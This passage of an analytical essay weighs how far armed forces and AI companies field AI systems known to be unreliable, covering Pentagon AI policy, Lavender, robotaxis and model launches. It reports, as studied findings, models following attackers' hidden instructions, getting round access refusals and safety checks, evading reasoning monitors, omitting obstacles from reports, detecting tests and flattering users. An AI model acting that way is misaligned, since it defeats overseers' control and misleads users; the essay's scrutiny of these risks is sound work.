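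Rivals may also prepare for the defence a country hopes to have rather than the one it has. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new Russian nuclear weapons as an answer to American missile defences, although the Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system could have stopped at most a tiny part of Russia's existing arsenal. An unreliable defence can therefore provoke much the same response as a reliable one without protecting the country as well.

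### What the cases share, and which cases are missing

In the three deliberate cases, a top leader set the date, and Haig's staff, Guderian and the Pentagon's test director, who were closer to the equipment or the testing, had objected. Infantrymen and tank crews, not the leaders, bore the consequences of the failures in 1916 and 1943. Taxpayers have paid for GMD, which has never faced a real attack.

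Much of what went wrong could have been discovered without combat. Exercises could have exposed the poor cooperation between tanks and infantry, German tests had already found the Panther's faults, and an inspection would have caught the corroded part in the interceptor's silo. However, only battle could show how German troops would react to a tank. Leaders who fielded these weapons early to learn from them therefore suffered serious harm to learn some lessons that they could have learned with far less.

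The enemy's reaction did not match how well the weapon worked. The Germans dismissed the tank, which later helped to defeat them, while Russia responded to a missile defence that could not have stopped its missiles. A planner who assumes that an enemy will judge a new weapon correctly may be wrong, because the enemy may underestimate or overestimate it.

These cases are famous, which makes them a poor guide to how often early fielding fails. Suppose armed forces field 100 unready weapons, of which 20 fail badly and 80 do well enough. If historians cover half of the failures but only one in twenty of the successes, readers will know of ten failures and four successes. Judging from those 14 cases, they will think the failure rate is 71%, when it is actually 20%.

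Less famous cases sometimes went well. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US Air Force used two prototypes of JSTARS, an aircraft whose radar tracks vehicles on the ground, years before the system was due to enter service. They flew 49 combat missions, and commanders were delighted with them. The Air Force had only two aircraft to look after, the manufacturer's engineers flew on board, and no other unit had given up its own methods for them. Cases where a government finished a weapon too late, or never fielded it, are the hardest to assess, because nobody can know which battles the weapon might have won.

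## How far do armed forces accept unreliable AI today?

There is more in public documents about how the United States weighs speed against reliability than about how any rival does. The most important document is the strategy memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, because it turned a preference for speed into orders with deadlines.

### What the January memorandum orders

Hegseth told the Department of War that military AI is a race in which "speed wins". The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office must report monthly on how quickly seven "pace-setting" projects deploy AI. These range from GenAI.mil, which offers commercial AI models to three million staff, to agents that help plan campaigns and carry out attacks. The office must also get new models to the forces within 30 days of public release, and meeting that deadline is to be a primary criterion for buying them.

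Hegseth set no comparable goal for reliability. He asks for figures on how much people use each system and how it affects their missions, and the mission figures could capture some errors. But he doesn't ask for failure rates or set a maximum. An official may therefore meet every target with a poor model, but will miss one if improving the model makes it late.

His order on testing is ambiguous. He wants to eliminate "blockers" to several things, including data sharing, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification". He clearly wants more data sharing and hiring, so he could also mean removing obstacles to testing. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he sees testing as an obstacle.

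A Pentagon "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, so it can't waive the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapons. It might be able to waive parts of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons, which requires testing and a review by senior officials. There is no public evidence that it has done this.

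In *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Abou-Elias and Hartung question how well the systems perform and ask who will be accountable for them. The charge of recklessness goes beyond Hegseth's text, which doesn't order anyone to field a system that has failed its tests. Recklessness is a reasonable worry with agents that help choose targets, but much less so with a chatbot that drafts emails.

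A definition from the Pentagon's AI office supports the view that Hegseth's "imperfect alignment" includes ordinary unreliability. According to *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, the office defines alignment as a measure of whether models "represent human preferences or values in their behaviors and outputs". A model that often gets its answers wrong would score badly on that measure even if it had no aims of its own.

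### The case for speed

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Hegseth argues more fully in his memorandum that experimenting in the field lets the forces update their systems faster than an enemy can adapt. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also recommends deploying AI tools to command centres during real operations, so that users gain experience and engineers hear what went wrong. Although CNAS worries a good deal about alignment, it calls the strategy's urgency appropriate.

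Fast updates can also reduce failures. Suppose the model in use makes 100 serious errors a month and its successor would make 50. Testing the successor for six months before switching would lead to 300 more errors than switching at once, while testing it for one month would lead to 50 more. This argument fails if the new model is worse at a given job, and the only way to find that out beforehand is to test it on that job. A 30-day limit leaves time for a short test if the testers are ready when the model comes out.

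### What the Pentagon has reported

Since January, officials and journalists have mostly reported results about use and speed. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, GenAI.mil grew from 80,000 daily users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. A Navy program reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. The Navy has also adopted its own strategy, which repeats Hegseth's trade-off between speed and alignment. It calls for warships to carry language models and agents that keep working when the enemy cuts communications.

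AI also helped American forces attack more targets. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir, sped up operations in the war against Iran. The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If 1% of those were wrongly chosen, that would be more than 130 mistakes. The published figures don't show the true error rate, or how many mistakes officers would have made without AI.

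The Pentagon may not know how much of the AI it uses is unreliable. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* argues that the Pentagon struggles to establish whether AI works in real use, partly because good benchmark studies are scarce. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* adds that many systems are proprietary, so the Pentagon may lack the data to monitor them. Officers' judgement could also get worse as they come to rely on AI. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), a former senior official who worked on AI in combat said that, given the pace of deployment, monitoring for such effects was "maybe" not in place.

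Hegseth has since extended the push for speed to drones. In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the services' scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the legislation the planners want.

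### A supplier that objected

In early 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude models for all lawful purposes. Nguyen and Horowitz recount in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that Anthropic refused to drop two contractual limits, which barred lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. OpenAI soon agreed to run its models on classified networks. The Decoder reports that OpenAI cited similar red lines but relied on contractual and technical safeguards. The US military reportedly used Claude for target analysis and strike planning in the Iran war.

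Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that the best current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary. The Pentagon's spokesman replied that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. If both men meant what they said, they disagreed mainly about who should set the limit. The dispute still matters as evidence because it shows that the supplier warned the Pentagon about the models' unreliability.

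A supplier's warning is also fairly credible when it costs the supplier money. Anthropic gave up government business to keep its limits on how its models could be used, whereas companies usually don't risk sales by admitting a defect until a customer has found it. But Anthropic also had its reputation with staff and other customers to consider, so the lost contracts don't measure how unreliable it thought its models were.

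### Reliability becomes a formal requirement

On 5 June President Trump signed a follow-up for all national security agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It orders the agencies to adopt AI faster, but also to ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Reliability is the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Robustness covers performance outside those conditions. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and correct it.

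Trump gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and gave agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline for the update in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The testing methods may stay partly classified.

Commentators disagree about what the June memorandum changes. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees "more continuity than change" from the Biden administration's policy, and his main doubt is whether the current administration will follow its own rules. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, reads the memorandum as requiring both speed and safeguards.

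Nguyen's reading fits the text best, but the text sets no maximum failure rate for any use, so the hardest decision, how much failure to accept, falls to the officials who define "as required". Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, argue that talk of a race serves to justify weaker risk thresholds. Their argument fits the January memorandum well, although the Pentagon had no numerical threshold for AI to lower. The memorandum instead weakened the pressure on officials to test systems before fielding them.

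Another clause could make failures harder to repair. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects troops from a supplier that switches off its product during a battle. But a company that discovers a dangerous fault would also need approval before withdrawing the model, whereas OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o on its own authority. The delay might be short, but officials would need enough expertise to judge the fault.

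### Fewer people to find the faults

The Pentagon has cut the office best placed to supply that expertise, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic tests of major weapons. In 2000, the director at the time warned against deploying the missile interceptors. Hegseth ordered the cuts in May 2025. His stated reason, in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), was that redundant work was affecting the Pentagon's ability to field the best systems quickly.

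The table's figures come from a GAO audit, as quoted in a letter from members of Congress who want Hegseth to reverse the cuts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Weapon programmes under oversight | 265 | 173 |
| Programmes per civilian post | 2.1 | 5.8 |

The last row somewhat overstates the change in workload, because the office also kept 15 service members and had not filled all its old posts. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) counted 94 employees before the cut. It quoted former officials who thought the cut might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety, since the armed services run the tests themselves.

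GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. But the remaining staff had more work than they could handle, and some lacked the expertise to oversee their programmes. They also lost access to a central store of test data for about two months. GAO warned that weapons could now reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls".

The office may be especially likely to miss new AI weapons. In February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast Pentagon route for developing prototypes. GAO reported concerns that the services might be using this route to avoid operational tests. By the end of July the Pentagon had removed the office's public annual reports from its website, according to the letter from Warren and her colleagues.

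According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would give the same office the added job of checking that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The bill would also write the review process of Directive 3000.09 into law, which would put it outside the authority of the Barrier Removal Board, and would create a register of failures and near misses. The register would be most useful if it also recorded how often the forces used each system.

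### What tests of language models can tell an army

*Off Target* surveys other researchers' work and includes no new experiments, so it can't show how often military AI fails. It mainly explains why a system might pass its tests and fail later. In one experiment it describes, researchers trained an agent to run through obstacle courses and reach a coin, which was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right and ignored it. The agent had learned to go right rather than to reach the coin, and nothing in its training could have revealed the difference. A targeting system could similarly learn to recognise something that appeared alongside enemy vehicles in its training images, such as a kind of road, instead of the vehicles themselves.

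Language models are also harder to test because they may detect that they are being tested. In some of Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test over 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for the previous model. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model linked to that suspicion, it misbehaved more.

These results come from 2025 models tested in office and coding scenarios that were often contrived. CNAS acknowledges that models have behaved better in real use than in experiments, and that hardly anyone has studied whether military settings make them behave worse. It argues that they might, because war produces situations unlike those in training and enemies try to create more of them. Developers also train models to be honest and harmless, but armed forces need some of them to keep secrets, deceive an enemy and assist in the use of force.

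Autonomy makes such faults harder to correct. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that autonomous weapons are most useful where communications fail, which is also where no person can step in. The drones in Ukraine show that accepting this risk can still make sense when the alternative is a weapon that usually misses, but it makes less sense when the alternative is a trained crew.

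CNAS recommends exercises in which a team plays a model working against its operators, to test whether the safeguards would stop it. It also advises agencies to buy from at least two independent developers, so that a flaw in one model doesn't disable everything. The Pentagon's preference for several suppliers serves the same purpose, although the department lost Anthropic, one of the leading suppliers, in a dispute.

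On this evidence, the American strategy clearly passes the test of motive, because Hegseth says he is racing. It mostly passes the test of freedom to wait, since no enemy forced the Pentagon to give AI to its office staff or to update its models within 30 days. The knowledge test is harder to apply, because Hegseth deliberately accepted uncertainty. He knowingly took a higher risk of failure, but there is no sign that he or his officials know the failure rates of the systems they are fielding, and the cuts to the testing office make them less likely to find out.

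### A measured error rate in Gaza

The evidence that an army knew its AI was unreliable is much stronger for Lavender, because the Israeli army reportedly measured the system's accuracy at 90% before relying on it. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target.

At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names on the reported list in about 206 hours. At ten minutes per name, the checks would have taken about 6,200 hours, or six days for 100 officers working ten hours a day. The army might not have had 100 suitable officers to spare, and ten minutes might not have been enough to expose a mistake. Still, it could probably have checked far more carefully without giving up the system or delaying its use for long. If the officers' accounts are accurate, Lavender passes the test of freedom to wait as well as the test of knowledge.

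The 10% error rate also covers only the identification step. It is the share of people marked as militants whom the system had marked wrongly, and the officers said that some of them had a loose connection to armed groups while others had none. One officer also said that the army had often bombed a house when the target wasn't at home. If that hypothetically happened in a fifth of attacks, only 72% would have hit a correctly identified person (0.9 × 0.8). Neither percentage includes the bystanders who died in attacks that hit the intended target.

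The army disputes the officers' accounts and says its analysts must examine each target independently. If they did so thoroughly, the 90% figure is weak evidence of whom the army attacked. The public evidence consists of anonymous testimony and official statements, which can't settle how thorough the analysts were.

It is hard to find a competitive motive for Israel's use of Lavender. Hamas had no comparable system, so the prize for being first in the decision rule was zero. The army went ahead because the system was immediately useful and people in Gaza bore nearly all the harm. Lavender is therefore strong evidence that an army may tolerate a known error rate when outsiders bear the harm, but weak evidence about how armies behave in a race.

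### China and Russia

Chinese military writers have been open about their doubts. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of CSET, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. The writers worried that AI systems were untrustworthy and hard to test, that China's military networks and sensors were too weak, and that the country lacked good combat data. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it can't easily collect more.

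These doubts haven't stopped the People's Liberation Army from trying to buy AI. The Decoder describes a Georgetown study of thousands of its procurement requests, which include systems for uncrewed combat vehicles, cyber defence and finding targets on land, at sea and in space. The requests show what the army wants, but not what it has put into use or how well those systems work. The journal articles also have limits, since their writers don't decide what the army fields and some may stress a weakness to get money to study it.

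Chinese leaders may also compare AI with officers they don't fully trust. Since about 2015, Chinese military media have complained of the "five incapables", meaning commanders who can't judge a situation, understand their orders, make decisions, deploy their troops or deal with surprises. A leader who believes these complaints might accept a machine that makes many mistakes. China has a competitive motive, the freedom to wait and a general awareness that AI can be unreliable, but there is no publicly known case of it fielding a particular system despite known failures.

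Russia's Uran-9, a small uncrewed tank, is a more concrete example, though it was mostly remote-controlled. Russia tested it in Syria in 2018. A Russian military researcher later reported that operators had lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. In towns they could control it only from a few hundred metres away, instead of several kilometres. He concluded that such vehicles would be unable to carry out ordinary combat tasks for another 10 to 15 years. The manufacturer said it had corrected the faults, and in early 2019 Russian officials announced that the army had adopted the vehicle. It has played little visible part in the war in Ukraine.

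The Uran-9 partly passes the knowledge test, depending on whether the repairs worked. Russia could certainly have waited, since its war in Syria did not depend on a robot tank. The motive is unclear, because prestige and the hope of exports could explain the decision just as well as a race with other armies could.

Russia's war in Ukraine has produced further failures but little information about what commanders expected. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down one of Russia's own experimental S-70 drones over Ukrainian territory, apparently because the drone's operators had lost control of it. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that Russia was using the V2U drone, which could search for and select targets with AI. Ukraine has recovered some of these drones and can examine their parts, but it can't tell from the wreckage how often the others chose the wrong target or whether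 anyone in Russia records those errors.

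## Do AI companies release systems they know to be unreliable?

Armed forces seldom publish how often their AI fails, but the leading AI companies publish some failure rates with each major model, in documents called system cards. The companies run most of the tests behind these figures before release, so a system card is good evidence that a company knew about the listed failures when it released the model.

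### What the companies measured

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model, in September 2026. The table compares it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, using results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, when told to ask before risky steps (the default) | 8.0% | 3.0% |
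| Followed an attacker's hidden instructions at least once in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Tried to get round a warning or a refusal of access | 64% | 19% |

OpenAI made the office tasks hard on purpose, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, though each task had a safe solution. It ran the test in the last row without the safeguards that would probably stop many such attempts. These failure rates therefore don't apply to ordinary use.

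The hidden-instruction test used 1,810 attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan. The success rate was 8.5% over 15 attempts, but a real attacker can try more than 15 times. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that rate would mean about 0.6% per attempt, and an attacker who tried 100 times would succeed at least once about 45% of the time. The real figure is likely to be lower, because some situations are probably much easier to attack than others.

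Factual errors are harder to quantify. OpenAI tested Astra on conversations in which users had caught earlier models making mistakes, and warned that error rates in this test would be much higher than in normal use. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5.1 factual questions without letting it look anything up. It declined fewer questions than Mythos 5, so it gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

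Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same model with stricter safeguards. It reports that while Anthropic's staff were using the model, monitoring caught it working around safety checks, or starting other agents with the checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of responses. If such a model gave a million responses a day, that rate could mean up to 100 cases daily. Anthropic released the model even though it had also found it less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors.

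Both companies disclosed new weaknesses in the models that followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found its new models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic on its model's "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in a biology exercise, such as citing marginally relevant papers.

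The measured rates may also be too low, because models can recognise tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's reviewers saw signs that this recognition affected a choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts they examined, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic did not estimate how much this recognition changed the model's behaviour.

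### Whether rivalry set the dates

A company can reduce the total number of failures by releasing a model that it knows sometimes fails. While OpenAI delayed Astra, its customers would have kept using Sol, which failed more often on every test in the table. In the decision rule, *N*, the number of extra failures from fielding early, may therefore be negative. The argument is weaker if people trust the new model with more dangerous work, or if it can do harm that the old one could not. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, and it was better than Sol at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

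The release dates may mean that Anthropic and OpenAI time their launches to compete with each other, but they could also be coincidence. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September, and OpenAI published Astra's two days later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed eight days later. Each company's two releases were only 10 or 11 weeks apart, and at that pace a launch would fall within eight days of a rival's about a quarter of the time by chance.

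Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative, and reported that only businesses would get Astra at first, to give them time to fix weaknesses the model might expose. OpenAI has accepted other delays. In August it paused part of the training of its next models for two weeks to improve security, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). In late September it pulled a planned release, as Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published four weeks later, covers GPT-6.1 Terra, which may or may not be the model it pulled. Delays of this length are a real sacrifice when leads last about three months.

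The companies behind the 2026 releases therefore knew their systems were unreliable and could have waited. Competition probably explains why they release models so often, but there is no good public evidence that it determined the date of any particular release.

Anthropic came closer to stating a trade-off when it launched Claude Fable 5. It said it had tuned the safeguards to release the model both safely and quickly, knowing that they would block some harmless requests. Anthropic thus accepted a known kind of failure to save time. Most of those failures affected its own customers, who could complain or leave, so Anthropic bore a fairly large share of the loss.

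### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, and people posted conversations in which it praised absurd business plans and congratulated a user for stopping their medication.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what OpenAI knew before it released a sycophantic model update. The automated tests looked good, and most of the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery, but none of the tests measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

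The testers' warning may have been more specific. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, New York Times, 2025) reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found that the update validated users too readily and went too far to keep them talking. But people who tried it were more likely to come back the next day, and OpenAI gave that result more weight than the team's concerns.

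OpenAI recognised the problem over the weekend, and on Sunday night its staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. The company then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good. It also planned tests for flattery, a trial stage for volunteers, and public notice of small updates. Outsiders can't easily check whether it has kept the promise to block launches. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 with a known tendency to leave out obstacles, which suggests that a measured fault doesn't always block a launch.

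OpenAI only partly knew that the update was unreliable, because it had a warning but no failure rate. It could have waited, since the old version worked. It had a commercial motive, since it wanted users to return more often, but nothing public suggests that it rushed the update because of a rival's plans. Its main mistake was giving too much weight to what it could measure.

### The chatbot race of 2022–23

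Rivalry is much more evident in the launches that began the chatbot boom. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with a warning that it sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers. Roose reported in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (2023) that OpenAI's leaders had worried about rivals releasing chatbots first. Anthropic had already trained an early version of Claude but held it back until March 2023.

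Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, put a chatbot into its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion a year in revenue. In *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (2023), Grant and Weise quote an email in which a Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, called it a "fatal error" to worry at that moment about "things that can be fixed later".

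Within days, the Bing chatbot had insulted and threatened users and told Roose that it loved him. Microsoft limited conversations to five questions. Its technology chief, Kevin Scott, said that such behaviour would have been impossible to discover in a laboratory. That may be true of the declaration of love, but a user in India, where Microsoft had been testing a version of the bot, had complained on the company's forum in November that it was rude. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that it might take time to reduce strange and inaccurate answers.

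Google announced its chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft's launch. An advertisement showed Bard making a false claim about a space telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public six weeks later. According to Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), one employee who tested Bard called it "a pathological liar", and reviewers judged it not ready. The head of their group, Jen Gennai, reportedly overruled them. Gennai said she had passed the question to senior managers, who decided that a limited, experimental launch with warnings was appropriate.

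Microsoft's and Google's launches pass all three tests, though Microsoft didn't foresee how its bot would behave in long conversations. Neither company was about to fail, and both knew their products often got facts wrong.

Microsoft gained little in search from moving first. StatCounter estimates that Bing's share of searches worldwide rose from about 3% in early 2023 to about 4% in 2025. If Bing's share of advertising rose as much, Microsoft gained about $2 billion a year, or less than 1% of its revenue. Google kept around 90% of searches and is now one of the three leading developers of AI models. OpenAI made the lasting gain, with more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users by October 2025. Anthropic lost much of the consumer market because of its delay, but it still built models as good as OpenAI's.

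### Less time for testing

Several reports from 2024 and 2025 suggest that competition shortened safety testing. OpenAI launched the original GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Employees told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed the safety tests into one week and planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful.

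In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), Criddle of the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to examine o3 before its planned release, whereas OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made testing faster.

Its reply is partly persuasive. A computer can do overnight the testing that took people weeks in 2022, so the number of days is a poor measure of how much testing a company did. But automated tests find only what someone thought to measure, as the flattering version of GPT-4o showed. People who spend longer with a model have more time to notice something unexpected.

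Safety documents also came late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the first model card for it three weeks later, saying the release had been experimental. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. A late document doesn't prove that the tests were late, but it means customers start using a model before they can read about its known faults.

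Astra's card, by contrast, came out on the day of release, and OpenAI then revised it repeatedly. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of failures in some tests did not show that the model was reliable elsewhere. Nineteen days after the launch, it corrected Astra's scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly. OpenAI deserves credit for such corrections, though checking for longer before release might have made some of them unnecessary.

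Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI, said when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike and the employees who spoke to reporters knew the company well, but people who are satisfied with their employer's testing rarely contact reporters, so these accounts can't show how common rushed testing was. The releases of o3 and the original GPT-4o both show haste under competitive pressure, but neither is a clear case of a company releasing a model after measuring a failure rate it considered unacceptable.

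The companies' broader reply is that gradual release, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, teaches them more than laboratory tests. Arithmetic supports this claim for rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, while a million real conversations would contain ten cases on average.

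This is a better argument for releasing a model to a few people than for releasing it to everyone. ChatGPT could have reached a million conversations with a tiny fraction of its users.

### Cruise and Waymo

Driverless taxi failures are easier to count because companies must report crashes and know how far their cars have driven. Two American companies also chose to roll out their services at different speeds. Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, had offered driverless rides near Phoenix since 2020 but did not charge for them in San Francisco until August 2023.

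Cruise wanted to expand to many more cities. Former employees told the New York Times that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, put speed before safety because he wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated Lyft. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

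Cruise's staff did not tell California's regulators clearly about the dragging, and three weeks later the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing safety and the missing information. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars, Vogt resigned, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it.

Cruise paid about $2 million in federal fines, which would hardly have deterred a company with its budget. Losing its permits did far more damage. A regulator that can close a business can make the deployer's loss from an accident much larger than the harm to the victim, so *s* in the decision rule can be well above 1. Cruise seems to have expanded as if *s* were small.

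Cruise did not know that its cars might drag someone, so the accident shows ignorance. Its expansion is closer to a deliberate choice. In November 2023 The Intercept reported, citing internal documents, that Cruise knew its cars had trouble recognising children and large holes in the road. Cruise answered that the risk to children was very low, and its own analysis of its first million driverless miles had found 54% fewer collisions than human drivers would have had. If the documents are accurate, Cruise's decision to expand despite those faults meets the three tests.

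Waymo has a much longer record. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison, because at the American average of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, crashes involving human drivers would have killed about three people over that distance.

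A self-driving car that is safer on average can still have a fault that would be unacceptable in a human driver. In 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Waymo changed the software, but the school district recorded more violations and asked the company to keep its cars off the road while pupils were travelling. Waymo knew about the fault and could have paused for a few hours a day, but it refused. It announced a recall in December. There is no public evidence that competition influenced the refusal, although rivals had begun to offer driverless rides in American cities.

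*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Kalra and Groves of the research organisation RAND, argued for accepting such faults. It compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were nearly perfect. Allowing them early saved more lives in almost every scenario modelled, because human drivers would kill people during the wait and the cars would improve with use. The argument holds only if the public tolerates the early accidents. The driverless car company Cruise lost its chance to improve its cars after one accident and a misleading account of it.

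On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one for a fault it could not yet fix, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

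These events harmed Waymo much less than the 2023 accident harmed Cruise. A week after the freeway ban, Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Its cars had injured nobody in the construction zone, and its long record gave regulators a reason to restrict one kind of driving instead of closing the service. Waymo could also take its cars off the roads where they were failing and keep operating elsewhere.

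## How should a competitor respond to a rival that accepts more failures?

In 2016 Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked what the US should do if a rival's autonomous weapons made decisions, "even if they're bad", faster than American teams of people and machines. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* uses his question to show how one side's automation can push the other to automate. A company faces a similar problem when a rival releases a faulty product first.

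A rival's early move can be a reason to match it or a reason to wait. Suppose the firm in the invented example for the decision rule bears half of the harm from failures. Fielding now would bring it $12 million from extra use and a better chance at a $50 million prize, but failures would cost it $20 million. It therefore breaks even if fielding now raises its chance of the prize by 16 percentage points. If the rival has just gone first and fielding now would still add 30 points, the firm gains $27 million before the cost of failures and should match. If the rival's head start has cut the 30 points to 10, the firm gains only $17 million and should wait.

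### What to find out about the rival

A competitor first needs to know how long the rival's lead will last. If the rival has already locked in its customers, hurrying adds little to the competitor's chance of winning the market. Hurrying also adds little if the lead will soon fade, because the competitor can win later with a better product. Accepting as many failures as the rival does makes the most sense when customers are not yet locked in but soon will be.

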